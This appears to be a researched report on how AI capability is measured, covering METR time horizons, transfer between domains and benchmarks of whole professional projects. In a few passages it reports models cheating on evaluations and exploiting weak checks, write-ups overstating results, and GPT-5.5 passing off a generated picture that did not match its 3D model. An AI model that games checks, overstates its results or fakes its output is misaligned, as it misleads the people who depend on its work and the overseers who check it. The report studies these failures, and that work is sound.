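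To measure how much a language model improves with practice, a tester has to keep the model and its harness fixed and change only how much experience it has. Suppose an old model completes 5 objectives whether it practises or not. One successor completes 10 either way, and another completes 10 without practice and 14 with it. Both successors at least double the old score, but only the second improves with practice. *LLM Skirmish*, a programming contest, makes this kind of comparison. Models write scripts that fight each other, and they can revise their scripts over five rounds. The organizers simulated matches between all the scripts from every round, so that early and late scripts faced the same opponents, and found that four of the five models had noticeably improved.

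A new version of the model may be better at accounting and make fewer careless errors, but the lender will still have to teach it which regional office reverses its signs, or keep that information where the new version can find it. Notes and scripts are ordinary files, so the lender can keep them after an upgrade, though advice written around an old model's weaknesses may no longer help. Extra weights are fitted to the model they were trained with, so the lender would usually have to train them again.

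## Whether gains in coding and mathematics carry over to open-ended work

Models have improved fastest on work that a program can check, but office work is full of judgments that can't be checked this way. For example, a program can confirm that the totals in an analyst's risk summary match the ledger, but not that she was right to worry about the borrower's largest customer or that the credit committee will find the summary useful.

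When Epoch AI looked for signs that AI progress had sped up, the three measures that showed acceleration were concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted these fields, and automatic checks make reinforcement learning easy to apply to them. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning programs without outside tools, although it had only about a year of earlier results for comparison. It warns that progress may not have sped up on work that is harder to check.

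How much this matters to the lender depends on what the model learns in training. Debugging many programs may teach it to test its assumptions and spot inconsistencies, which would also help with credit decisions. If it mostly learns about programs, it will produce excellent spreadsheets for the lender without giving better advice.

### Scores that rise together

Epoch AI found rank correlations between benchmarks of about 0.7 even across different categories, which suggests that something general is improving. It also combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scored 166 on this index, two points more than Claude Fable 5.1 and four more than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 170 on mathematics alone but 164 on software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. So the overall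 score isn't enough to tell which model is better at a given job, even between two fields with many automatic checks.

A common factor also can't show that skill carries over between fields, because developers may simply have paid to improve each one.

Correlation also doesn't measure how good the models are. Suppose three models pass 50, 70 and 90 per cent of coding tests and give acceptable credit advice 1, 2 and 3 per cent of the time. The two rankings agree perfectly, but all three models are too unreliable to give credit advice. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a less extreme result from Epoch AI, which tried six models on its own staff's work. None met Epoch AI's standard for employees, including the two at the top of the index.

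The benchmarks are a biased sample because many cover only work that is easy to grade, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch*. To find out whether skill in one subject produces skill in another, researchers have to train a model on the first and test it on the second.

### Training on one subject and testing on others

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning. Most of those that did well in mathematics had not carried their gains over to other subjects, such as science questions, planning and coding. Because these models differed in many ways, the researchers then trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, on mathematics alone. Copies trained by reinforcement learning generalized well to other subjects, while those trained to imitate written solutions often lost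 general ability.

The training method therefore mattered at least as much as the subject. In the study, imitation changed the model's internal workings and writing style much more than reinforcement learning did, which may be why imitation damaged unrelated skills.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues found a limit to this transfer in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025). They collected 92,000 problems with automatic checks in six subjects. Models readily improved at mathematics, coding and science when trained on other subjects, but needed direct training to improve much at logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables. Cheng and colleagues attribute this difference to pretraining data, which contains far more mathematics, code and science than the other subjects. If they are right, training on mathematics would help the lender's model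 more with ordinary accounting than with the firm's home-made format.

Training on puzzles can also improve a model's mathematics. In *Logic-RL* (2025), Xie, Gao and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 5,000 puzzles about working out who is lying. Its scores on two mathematics competitions, AIME and AMC, rose by 125 and 38 per cent of their starting values. The AIME score could more than double only because it started low, so that gain is less impressive than it sounds.

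The three transfer experiments above all used Qwen models, and their results may partly reflect a peculiarity of that model family. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues rewarded a Qwen model for correct answers, and its score on a mathematics test rose by 29.1 points. When they gave rewards at random, it still rose by 21.4 points. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so the training must have brought out habits the model already had. Random rewards did little for models from other families.

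More importantly for office work, nearly all the subject areas in these experiments had answers that a program could mark. Advising a credit committee is very different from solving competition mathematics problems. The customer-support training by Mehta and colleagues came closer to office work because a rubric graded the model's work, and the model gained about seven percentage points on Toolathlon, an outside test. A more direct experiment would give one of two copies of a strong model extra reinforcement learning in code and mathematics, then ask credit officers to compare the copies' advice without knowing which copy wrote it.

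### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long it takes skilled people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task that a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals, who average about five years of relevant experience, to complete software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. METR uses estimates when it lacks reliable times. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR's staff check for cheating.

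METR next fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length. One way to write the curve is

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon and *k* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half. With a horizon of two hours and a *k* of 1, which is an illustrative value, the predictions are:

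| Time a person needs | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 67% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 33% |
| 8 hours | 20% |

The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, not how long it can work alone. When models succeed, they are typically several times faster than the human experts. A model with a 50 per cent success rate may still succeed reliably on some tasks and fail reliably on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A lender that could tell these groups apart would get much more out of the model than its average success rate would lead one to expect.

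In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, they usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested. They were also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

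### How far to trust the numbers

Before the November update, METR was running out of tasks hard enough for the best models. In January, METR (2026) had enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer, but there were still only 31 of these. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the times for the longest tasks were more often guesses. By May, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

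Estimates of how long the tasks take people are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for people's failed attempts, which METR's averages leave out, and this raised the models' horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning 27 hours into 12 or 62. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. At the current pace, horizons would grow by a factor of 2.3 in a little over four months, so such an error matters little to forecasts for the next few years.

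A doubling of the time horizon may not always represent the same amount of progress, though. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute tasks were almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Current models are well past the 30-minute mark, so this mostly affects how to interpret the earlier part of the trend.

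These checks make the rapid growth hard to dismiss as a statistical accident. They can't show whether the tasks resemble other people's jobs.

### Why 27 hours is not three days of office work

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people who share METR's chart often imply that AI will soon replace a large fraction of knowledge workers. METR itself denies that an eight-hour horizon would let AI automate all jobs. One reason is that its human experts know nothing about a project beyond the instructions. A two-hour task in METR's sense is one the lender's analyst could finish in two hours in her first week. By her fourth week she might need 20 minutes, because she would know about the late leases and where to find the old summaries.

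Time horizons also vary between fields. METR studied nine existing benchmarks in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). In software, mathematics contests and science questions, the best models had horizons of roughly one to several hours. On tests that required clicking around in ordinary computer programs, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, though growing at a similar rate. Those models are now old, but METR still expects horizons on economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude.

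If horizons double every 3.6 months, a field where they are 100 times shorter is only about two years behind. This is the most hopeful reading of METR's work for people who expect broad transfer, but it assumes that the lagging field improves at the same pace, and METR's evidence for similar growth comes from benchmarks that a program can score.

Most of METR's tasks are also self-contained, with a clear definition of success. Its original study found that models did worse on messier tasks. In August 2025, METR gave an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two open-source projects and graded the work both with automatic tests and by human review. The agent passed the automatic tests 38 per cent of the time. METR's reviewers read a sample of the solutions as the projects' maintainers would, and found none ready to use. Some lacked adequate documentation or tests of their own, and others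 were poorly written. Even the solutions that passed the automatic tests needed an average of 26 minutes of repair, on tasks that took a person 1.3 hours.

The test was small, and the model is almost two years old. Half an hour of repair also still saves time, provided that someone can tell which solutions are worth repairing. But the result shows a problem with scores based on automatic tests, which check only what the test writer thought to include. A program could approve a risk summary because every number was correct, even if the only important warning was buried on page nine.

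More recently, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how well agents do work that the company's own researchers give them. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours without help. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of complex programming tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. A 27-hour horizon, with the same slope as in the table above, would imply about 90 per cent success on a three-hour task. The comparison is rough, since the models may differ and the slope is only illustrative, but the gap between 90 and 46 per cent is large enough to matter. Much of this work was programming, so the shortfall can't come only from moving outside the field that developers trained for.

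Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap at a stricter standard of 80 per cent success. By Naam's calculation, horizons estimated from benchmarks were 33 times longer than the horizon implied by OpenAI's internal data, and 41 times longer than the one implied by Google's. The calculation converts scores on Epoch AI's index into METR horizons, and critics questioned whether the index was suitable for this.

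They also objected that some real tasks may be impossible as assigned. If no one can do 15 per cent of a firm's requests, a model has to succeed on 94 per cent of the rest to reach the 80 per cent standard, and its measured horizon could fall to a few minutes. People would also do badly by that measure. To know how much of the gap comes from the models, OpenAI would have to give the same requests to new employees, as METR does with its own tasks.

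### New problems, solved and unsolved

Models have had their clearest successes on unsolved problems in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, showing that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. If they all ran the whole time, that is about a century of work for a single agent. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. Anthropic says its model found the core algorithm with no human input. In November, AI also contributed to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

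People guided some of this work. The mathematician Carlo Pagano, for example, guided Google DeepMind's agents when they proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory, according to Radar Digital. But the answers were new, and in the most important cases a computer checked the proofs line by line.

Models have also succeeded on ordinary research problems in physics. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. Astra got the right final answer on 49, at an average cost of under $3 each. Several of its answers looked wrong at first, but the researchers then found that the mistakes were in their own solutions.

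Models seem to do much worse when they have to produce a good research idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's InnovationEval, which tests whether models can invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper they have not seen. That method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The models could use thousands of dollars' worth of computing time for experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol's best method achieved 15 per cent of the improvement from the human researchers' method, and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2 per cent. Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the method.

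This is only one comparison, and a hard one. Researchers publish the methods that worked, so the models were compared with a success selected from many attempts. Most human researchers with the same budget would probably fail to match it too.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer them, and they did all the engineering without human help. The researchers who wrote the papers graded the agents' answers and rejected both.

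Those authors knew the questions better than any other reviewer would, but they may also have preferred their own approach. NeurIPS rejects about three-quarters of submissions, so rejection doesn't put the agents far below the average researcher. Two questions are too few to give a failure rate, but the study does show an agent completing every technical step and still producing work that experts in the subject wouldn't accept. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that most benchmarks would miss this because they test narrow tasks where success is easy to verify.

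The failures partly resemble those in simpler settings. In Epoch AI's test, the models' write-ups overstated their results, so a manager who read only the summary would have been misled. In the Earthborne Rangers games, models kept returning to one type of deck when they should have tried several, and a researcher who did the same would miss the better idea. Models also exploit weak checks. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that a review of GPT-5's reasoning found many cases of cheating. A proof checker will catch a model that cheats on a proof, but in open-ended work the only check may be the person who asked for the work.

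### What might explain the split

METR's hard-to-score tasks help to separate the possible causes. In one of them, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff didn't consider a single one useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The results so far look like this:

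| Task | How a model could check its work | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes problem | Cheaply, with a program that verifies proofs | Solved |
| Physics calculations | By redoing the derivation | 49 of 50 correct |
| New training method | With slow and expensive experiments | At most 15% of the human gain for models new to it |
| Two AI research questions | By experiment in part, but not for overall quality | Engineering done, both results rejected |
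| Designing evaluations | Hardly at all before experts read them | None useful |
| Scoring philosophical arguments | No outside check | Below human level |

The table fits the idea that models do best where they can check their work, but being able to check isn't enough. In Epoch AI's test, a model could measure exactly how much its new method helped, and it still did poorly. The cost of each check may matter more. A proof checker can reject a faulty step in seconds, so thousands of agents can try thousands of approaches. Testing a new training method requires an experiment on expensive chips, and a few thousand dollars doesn't buy many, so a researcher has to guess which ideas are worth trying. Epoch AI could find out whether money is the main obstacle by repeating the test with a hundred times the budget.

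Task length explains less. The Navier–Stokes proof took enormous work, while scoring a philosophical argument is presumably a short task. Length probably matters when errors build up unnoticed, which is more likely on a long task without checks along the way.

People set the question in every row of the table, so the models' failures there don't show that they are bad at choosing the right question. The models had to choose an approach, and in mathematics they chose well enough. Their ability to pick worthwhile questions is mostly untested, except in the evaluation designs, where part of the job was to think of something worth measuring. This gap may be less urgent for office work, since managers choose most of a new employee's questions too.

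Poor judgment about quality explains more of the failures. A model that can't tell a promising idea from a weak one will waste experiments, and one that can't tell good work from mediocre work won't know when to keep revising. Evaluating philosophical arguments tests this judgment most directly, because the models didn't have to plan a project or produce anything long. But philosophers themselves disagree about which arguments are good, so differences in taste could explain some of the shortfall.

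Judgment is also harder to train with the methods that worked for code. A developer can pay experts to grade thousands of pieces of work, but the model learns to predict those experts' grades, including their mistakes. The lender could train a model on its credit committee's decisions. Because the model would match the committee's decisions, it would be useful for routine applications but wouldn't help correct the committee's mistakes.

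Even so, models show signs of improving at evaluation design. METR rated them "clearly below the bar" a year ago, while Opus 5.5 is now "borderline above the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless the bar is lower than usefulness or the two statements cover different models. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

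## Tests on whole pieces of professional work

Researchers have begun to test AI models by giving them whole pieces of professional work and judging the finished product, much as a client would. Scores vary widely between tests. In February 2026, the best models equalled or beat professionals on 74 per cent of the tasks in one test and 4 per cent of those in another.

### The Remote Labor Index

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built a test mostly from jobs that freelancers had already finished. They recruited 358 people through Upwork, an online marketplace, and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. After discarding most of these and adding some work from elsewhere, they had 240 projects in fields such as video, architecture, product design, audio and data analysis. The average project had taken a professional 29 hours and cost $633,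 though half took less than 11.5 hours.

The agent gets the brief and the input files. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's does, so that a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The researchers had first tried detailed rubrics, but found that a design could meet every item and still look amateurish.

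The researchers report that evaluators agreed 94.4 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence that the grading was reliable, because almost every project failed, and two people who each passed 3 per cent of projects at random would agree about as often. The researchers' own checks are better evidence. They re-examined every pass, and when they graded a random sample of 50 projects themselves, they found no work that evaluators had wrongly rejected.

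In October 2025, the best agent was Manus, which passed 2.5 per cent of the projects. These were cheaper than average, so it earned only 1.2 per cent of the money. The best scores have risen since then (the last column assumes that all 240 projects counted):

| Published | System | Automation rate | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| By February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
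| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

Some reports give Fable 5's rate as 16.1 per cent, including Import AI (2026) and Human Progress' *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which quotes the original announcement. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that evaluators could cover only 218 projects before the US government restricted access to the model. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22 of the 240 projects, its rate would have been 14.6 per cent. The current version of the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8 per cent, as does the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The two rates are consistent with 35 passes out of 218 and then 38 out of 240, so Fable 5 probably passed three of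 the 22 missing projects. The revision is small compared with the uncertainty from testing only 240 projects, which gives a range of roughly 12 to 21 per cent.

Some of the rise came from giving agents more time, software and feedback. In the first round, many agents had an hour per project and little suitable software. By July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticized each draft as a demanding client would. But *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that Opus 4.5 scored only about 4 per cent even after the researchers lengthened the time limit and installed more software. In July, Fable 5 scored almost twice as high as Opus 4.8 in much the same setup, so better models must account for a good part of the gain.

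Fable 5 had a larger budget, $150 per project instead of $50, because it costs more to run. If it spent the full $150 each time, each accepted project would cost about $950 in computing, more than the freelancers' average price. Most projects presumably cost less to attempt, but the client would also have to work out which one in six attempts to keep.

There seem to be no published results for GPT-6 Astra or other models released since July, so the best available figure is about five months old.

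### An accepted project and a rejected one

One project that Manus completed successfully was a pair of Halloween-themed Facebook ads. The client supplied pictures of the dishes to feature and the exact wording, including a discount and a coupon code. Manus could use an image generator for the seasonal decoration, and anyone can check the wording at a glance.

Another project, which had many more parts, was to redesign a bathroom and furnish an apartment. The client supplied a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements. The brief required three bathroom designs, each with a 3D model and at least three pictures. It also required six furniture layouts, and plans of the lighting, electrical points and floor finishes for the chosen layout. A professional reported spending 22 hours on the work.

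GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the bathroom, but it made the picture with an image generator. The picture didn't match its 3D model, which was misshapen and had no surface textures. Fable 5 produced a more accurate floor plan and a more detailed model. The Center for AI Safety says a client still wouldn't accept this project or either of the other two Fable 5 projects it shows.

Failures in the first round were often cruder. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6 per cent of the agents' work, missing or incomplete parts in 35.7 per cent, unusable files in 17.6 per cent and inconsistencies in 14.8 per cent. The failures included a video that ran for eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many failures to agents' inability to check their own work, especially when checking requires inspecting a building from several sides or playing a game. This fits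 the pattern in mathematics and code, where models do best when their work is easy to check.

### GDPval, APEX-Agents and OSWorld 2.0

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers a broader range of office work. The researchers, who work for OpenAI, recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write 1,320 tasks for 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. The tasks take people about seven hours on average. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a quotation that meets World Health Organization standards. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and choose the one they prefer, or declare a tie.

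GPT-5.2 Pro had the best score in February 2026, with 60 per cent wins and 14 per cent ties. There seems to be no newer figure of this kind, and OpenAI left GDPval out of the results tables for Astra. The company Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, in which an AI judge compares models with each other. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that Opus 5 scored 1861 on it, over 100 points more than Fable 5. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 100-point lead means winning about 64 per cent of comparisons. When Brand and Burnham reviewed this version, it included no human work, so it couldn't show how models compared with professionals.

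*APEX-Agents* has shorter tasks but includes more irrelevant material with them. Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) recruited 256 experts, including former investment bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers, through the data company Mercor. Teams spent five to ten days acting out each of 33 client projects, with one expert playing the customer. They sent emails, did research and produced spreadsheets and slides, leaving an average of 166 files per project. Experts then wrote 480 tasks that an agent can complete using these files. In one task, the agent has to calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio from the share price in a valuation model and the earnings in a particular set of accounts. Other experts tried 96 of the tasks and took an average of about 1.4 hours on each.

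An AI model marks the agent's work against about four criteria, and the agent must meet all of them to pass. Gemini 3 Flash had the best score in January, at 24.0 per cent. It passed 36.7 per cent of the tasks at least once in eight attempts, but only 13.4 per cent in all eight.

Scores have risen steeply since, but the test has changed too. In July, Mercor's *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard* put Opus 5 first with 43.5 per cent, although Mercor had earlier given Gemini 3.5 Flash 49.6 per cent, so the company evidently changed something in between. By September, Mercor had a revised version of the test, in which agents sometimes have to search messy messages for information that the task leaves out. In the autumn, Mercor's *APEX newsletter* listed Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4 per cent, Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5 and Opus 5.5 at 73.5.

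The rise probably overstates how much models have improved. While writing the original tasks, the experts tried them on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro and made them harder. Some of the difficulty must have come from those models' particular weaknesses, which newer models may not share. Mercor also published the 480 tasks with their answers, so developers could have trained on them.

OSWorld 2.0 tests whether models can operate ordinary software with a mouse and keyboard, as much of this work requires. Astra scored 72.6 per cent and took about 40 minutes a task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 per cent and took about 75 minutes. Both scores come from a subset of tasks that work without internet access, and they include partial credit, so Astra may have finished fewer than 72.6 per cent of those tasks. Forty minutes is a long time for a colleague to wait, but it matters little for work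 that can run overnight.

### Why the scores are so far apart

The three tests of professional work compare as follows:

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Freelancers' past projects | Professionals in 44 occupations | Bankers, consultants and lawyers |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 7 hours | Under 2 hours |
| Main output | Video, images, 3D models, audio | Office documents | Short written answers |
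| Judge | People, asking if a client would accept it | People, choosing the better work | AI model with a checklist |
| Best score, February 2026 | 4% | 74% | 30% |
| Latest best score | 15.8% (July) | No comparable figure | 82.4% (autumn, revised test) |

The mix of media explains much of the difference in scores between the tests. The Remote Labor Index includes only work that evaluators could judge in a web browser, so it leans towards pictures and sound, where models are weaker. Mazeika and colleagues also left out content writing, because AI could already do many of those jobs. In APEX-Agents, 422 of the original 480 tasks need only a written message, and the best models scored 5 to 7 points lower on tasks that required a file. The lender's work is nearly all text and spreadsheets, so the Remote Labor Index probably understates what a model could do there.

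The length of the work seems to matter less. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the Remote Labor Index projects by how long they had taken people, the models' pass rates stayed flat or rose slightly with length. This is evidence against Brand and Burnham's suggestion that longer projects partly explain the low scores. Transcribing music is still too hard for the models, though a skilled professional can do it quickly. Yet the models can finish in minutes some coding or digital art that would take a person hours. METR's time horizons therefore can't predict which of these projects a model will complete.

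The tests also set different standards. GDPval compares the AI's work with a professional's, so a memo with a gap can win if the professional's memo has a bigger one. Two equally good professionals would each win about half of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie. On the Remote Labor Index, the AI has to match work that was good enough for a client, and one missing file can make it fail. Nobody seems to have measured how often a second freelancer would pass, so it is unclear what score would count as human level on that test.

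*Apodex 1.1* (2026) notes that GDPval emphasizes the quality of the finished product, while APEX-Agents emphasizes carrying a job through many files and applications. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index give the agent the information it needs and little else. APEX-Agents mixes that information with irrelevant files, but scores on it have passed 80 per cent, so such files no longer look like a serious obstacle.

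Models have more trouble when information is missing. Mercor (2026) found that in the revised test, a model might search the messages for a missing figure in one attempt and not look at all in the next. The lender's analyst would presumably check her inbox every time after being told once. Astra was the most consistent of the leading models tested, but it passed all four attempts on only 56.3 per cent of tasks.

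AI judges can also distort scores. The Center for AI Safety built one and tuned it until it passed about as much of the older models' work as human judges did, roughly 3 per cent. It then passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3 per cent for human judges, and 18.8 per cent of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3 per cent. Noticing that GPT-5.5 had faked its bathroom picture requires opening the 3D model in the right software, which agents are still bad at. APEX-Agents has less of this problem because its criteria mostly concern facts. Its judge agreed with human experts on 98.5 per cent of these criteria.

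The harness matters too, though its effect is hard to measure when few projects pass. GPT-5's rate on the Remote Labor Index rose from 0.8 to 1.7 per cent when it typed commands instead of clicking on a screen, but that is an increase from two projects to four. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) notes that its APEX-Agents scores aren't directly comparable with those on the public leaderboard, which uses more reasoning and newer software.

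### What self-contained tasks leave out

Brand and Burnham, who reviewed the three tests for Epoch AI, expect models that improve on them to become more useful in practice. But they conclude that even very high scores wouldn't show that AI could do a whole job, because the tasks are too self-contained. The agent gets one set of instructions, works alone and hands in one result. It can't ask the client what she meant or revise its work after her comments, and it rarely has to consider a company's wider policies or strategy. They think high scores would change other professions much as coding agents have changed programming, with people spending more time planning, delegating and checking.

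A typical GDPval task resembles the cash-flow forecast from the analyst's first week at the lender. The revised APEX-Agents tasks are a little closer to her second week, because the agent has to notice that something is missing. None of these tests resembles her fourth week, because they don't measure whether an agent improves from one task to the next.

Tests of separate tasks also don't show how errors accumulate. Signal65, which tests AI models commercially, found that one model completed 98.6 per cent of single tasks but only about 90 per cent of five-step workflows in the hardest role tested.

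Mazeika and colleagues would draw a stronger conclusion from a very high score. They compare AI with the electronic calculator, which replaced people who did sums for a living but couldn't do the jobs they moved to next. They argue that an AI that could do all current remote work "without overfitting" would probably have general skills that it could also use in new jobs. It is hard to verify that a model hasn't overfitted. The researchers keep 230 of their projects private so that models can't memorize the answers, but developers can still train models on thousands of similar projects. The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Testing the same models on work from some of the other 41 would help show how well their skills transfer.

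Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matches 29 benchmarks to the US government's list of occupational tasks, and estimates that Americans spend 90 per cent of their working hours on tasks with little or no benchmark coverage. This probably exaggerates the gap, because it includes physical work and the map leaves out many benchmarks, including those on which models already do very well. But some office jobs are clearly missing. For example, the benchmarks cover hardly any of a legal secretary's tasks, though they cover many of a lawyer's.

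### Testing a model over weeks in one firm

Testing whether a model adapts to a job would require following it for longer. The lender could give a model an email account and access to the ledger for eight weeks, with the same assignments as a newly hired analyst. Colleagues would answer questions and correct drafts for both, and record how many minutes this took. Some of the necessary information would be known only to those colleagues, and at least one procedure would change halfway through.

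The lender would keep the same model and harness throughout, and could also run a second copy and erase its notes every evening. If both copies improved equally, the later assignments were probably just easier. Some assignments couldn't be graded for months, until it was clear whether the borrowers the model rated as safe had kept up their payments. One firm could supply only a few dozen substantial assignments in that time, so the result would be noisy. Outside researchers would also need access to confidential records, which many firms would refuse to give.

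Parts of such a test already exist. *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026) uses ThinkingBox-Bench, a set of 516 support tasks for organizations such as an online bank, a car insurer and a hotel business. A simulated customer or employee has private information the agent needs. The agent must also leave the firm's records in exactly the right state, so it fails if it makes the correct decision but enters it in a nonstandard form.

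Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. This comes closer to a real workplace, but comparing models on a set of assignments can't show whether any of them would learn the job.

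## What workplaces and employment data show

Employers run a rough version of the eight-week test whenever they choose between giving work to a model and hiring someone. So far, they have given models little work. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI use is growing rapidly in the United States, but that most firms use it lightly or not at all.

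### Why firms have been slow

In December 2025, Patel argued that firms were slow to adopt AI because the models couldn't do most of the work. He called the usual explanation, that new technology takes a long time to spread, "cope". He argued that a model that worked like a person would be easier to take on than a person, because it could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes and a second copy of a proven model would be as good as the first. Companies hire people all the time, even though it is hard to tell good applicants from bad ones. Patel also quoted Byrnes, who observed that skilled, enterprising immigrants fit into a new economy immediately and expected truly general AI to do the same.

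Patel also compared AI laboratories' revenue with knowledge workers' earnings. The workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he put the laboratories' revenue four orders of magnitude lower, which would be a few billion. That comparison exaggerates the gap in ability, because competition pushes the price of a model's work down towards the cost of computing. If models did all knowledge work at a hundredth of what people charge, the laboratories would earn hundreds of billions, so price alone could explain two of the four orders of magnitude. His revenue figure is also old, and Carollo and colleagues report that the companies that make models have since grown extremely fast. Revenue also measures demand rather than breadth of skill, since a laboratory could earn a lot from programmers even if its models were useless to a lender.

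Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, attributes more of the delay to firms. In an interview with 冯 (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗*, he said that most firms had not yet used AI on a large scale. Some had hired many people to work out how to use it, so they were working more hours for the same output. Perhaps 10 per cent of firms had learned to use it and become much more productive. Furman expects the firms that are still struggling to follow a J-curve, in which productivity dips before it rises, and thinks firms use only a fraction of what existing models can do.

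Mowshowitz argues in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that firms will eventually redesign their work around what models do well. He adds that it makes sense for most firms not to invest heavily in adapting a model while models are improving so fast. A firm might therefore wait even if the current model could do the job.

If the models' lack of ability is the main obstacle, use should jump soon after a better model comes out, even at firms that change nothing else. If the firms themselves are the main obstacle, they should keep finding gains from the same model for years, and gains should vary widely among similar firms with access to the same models.

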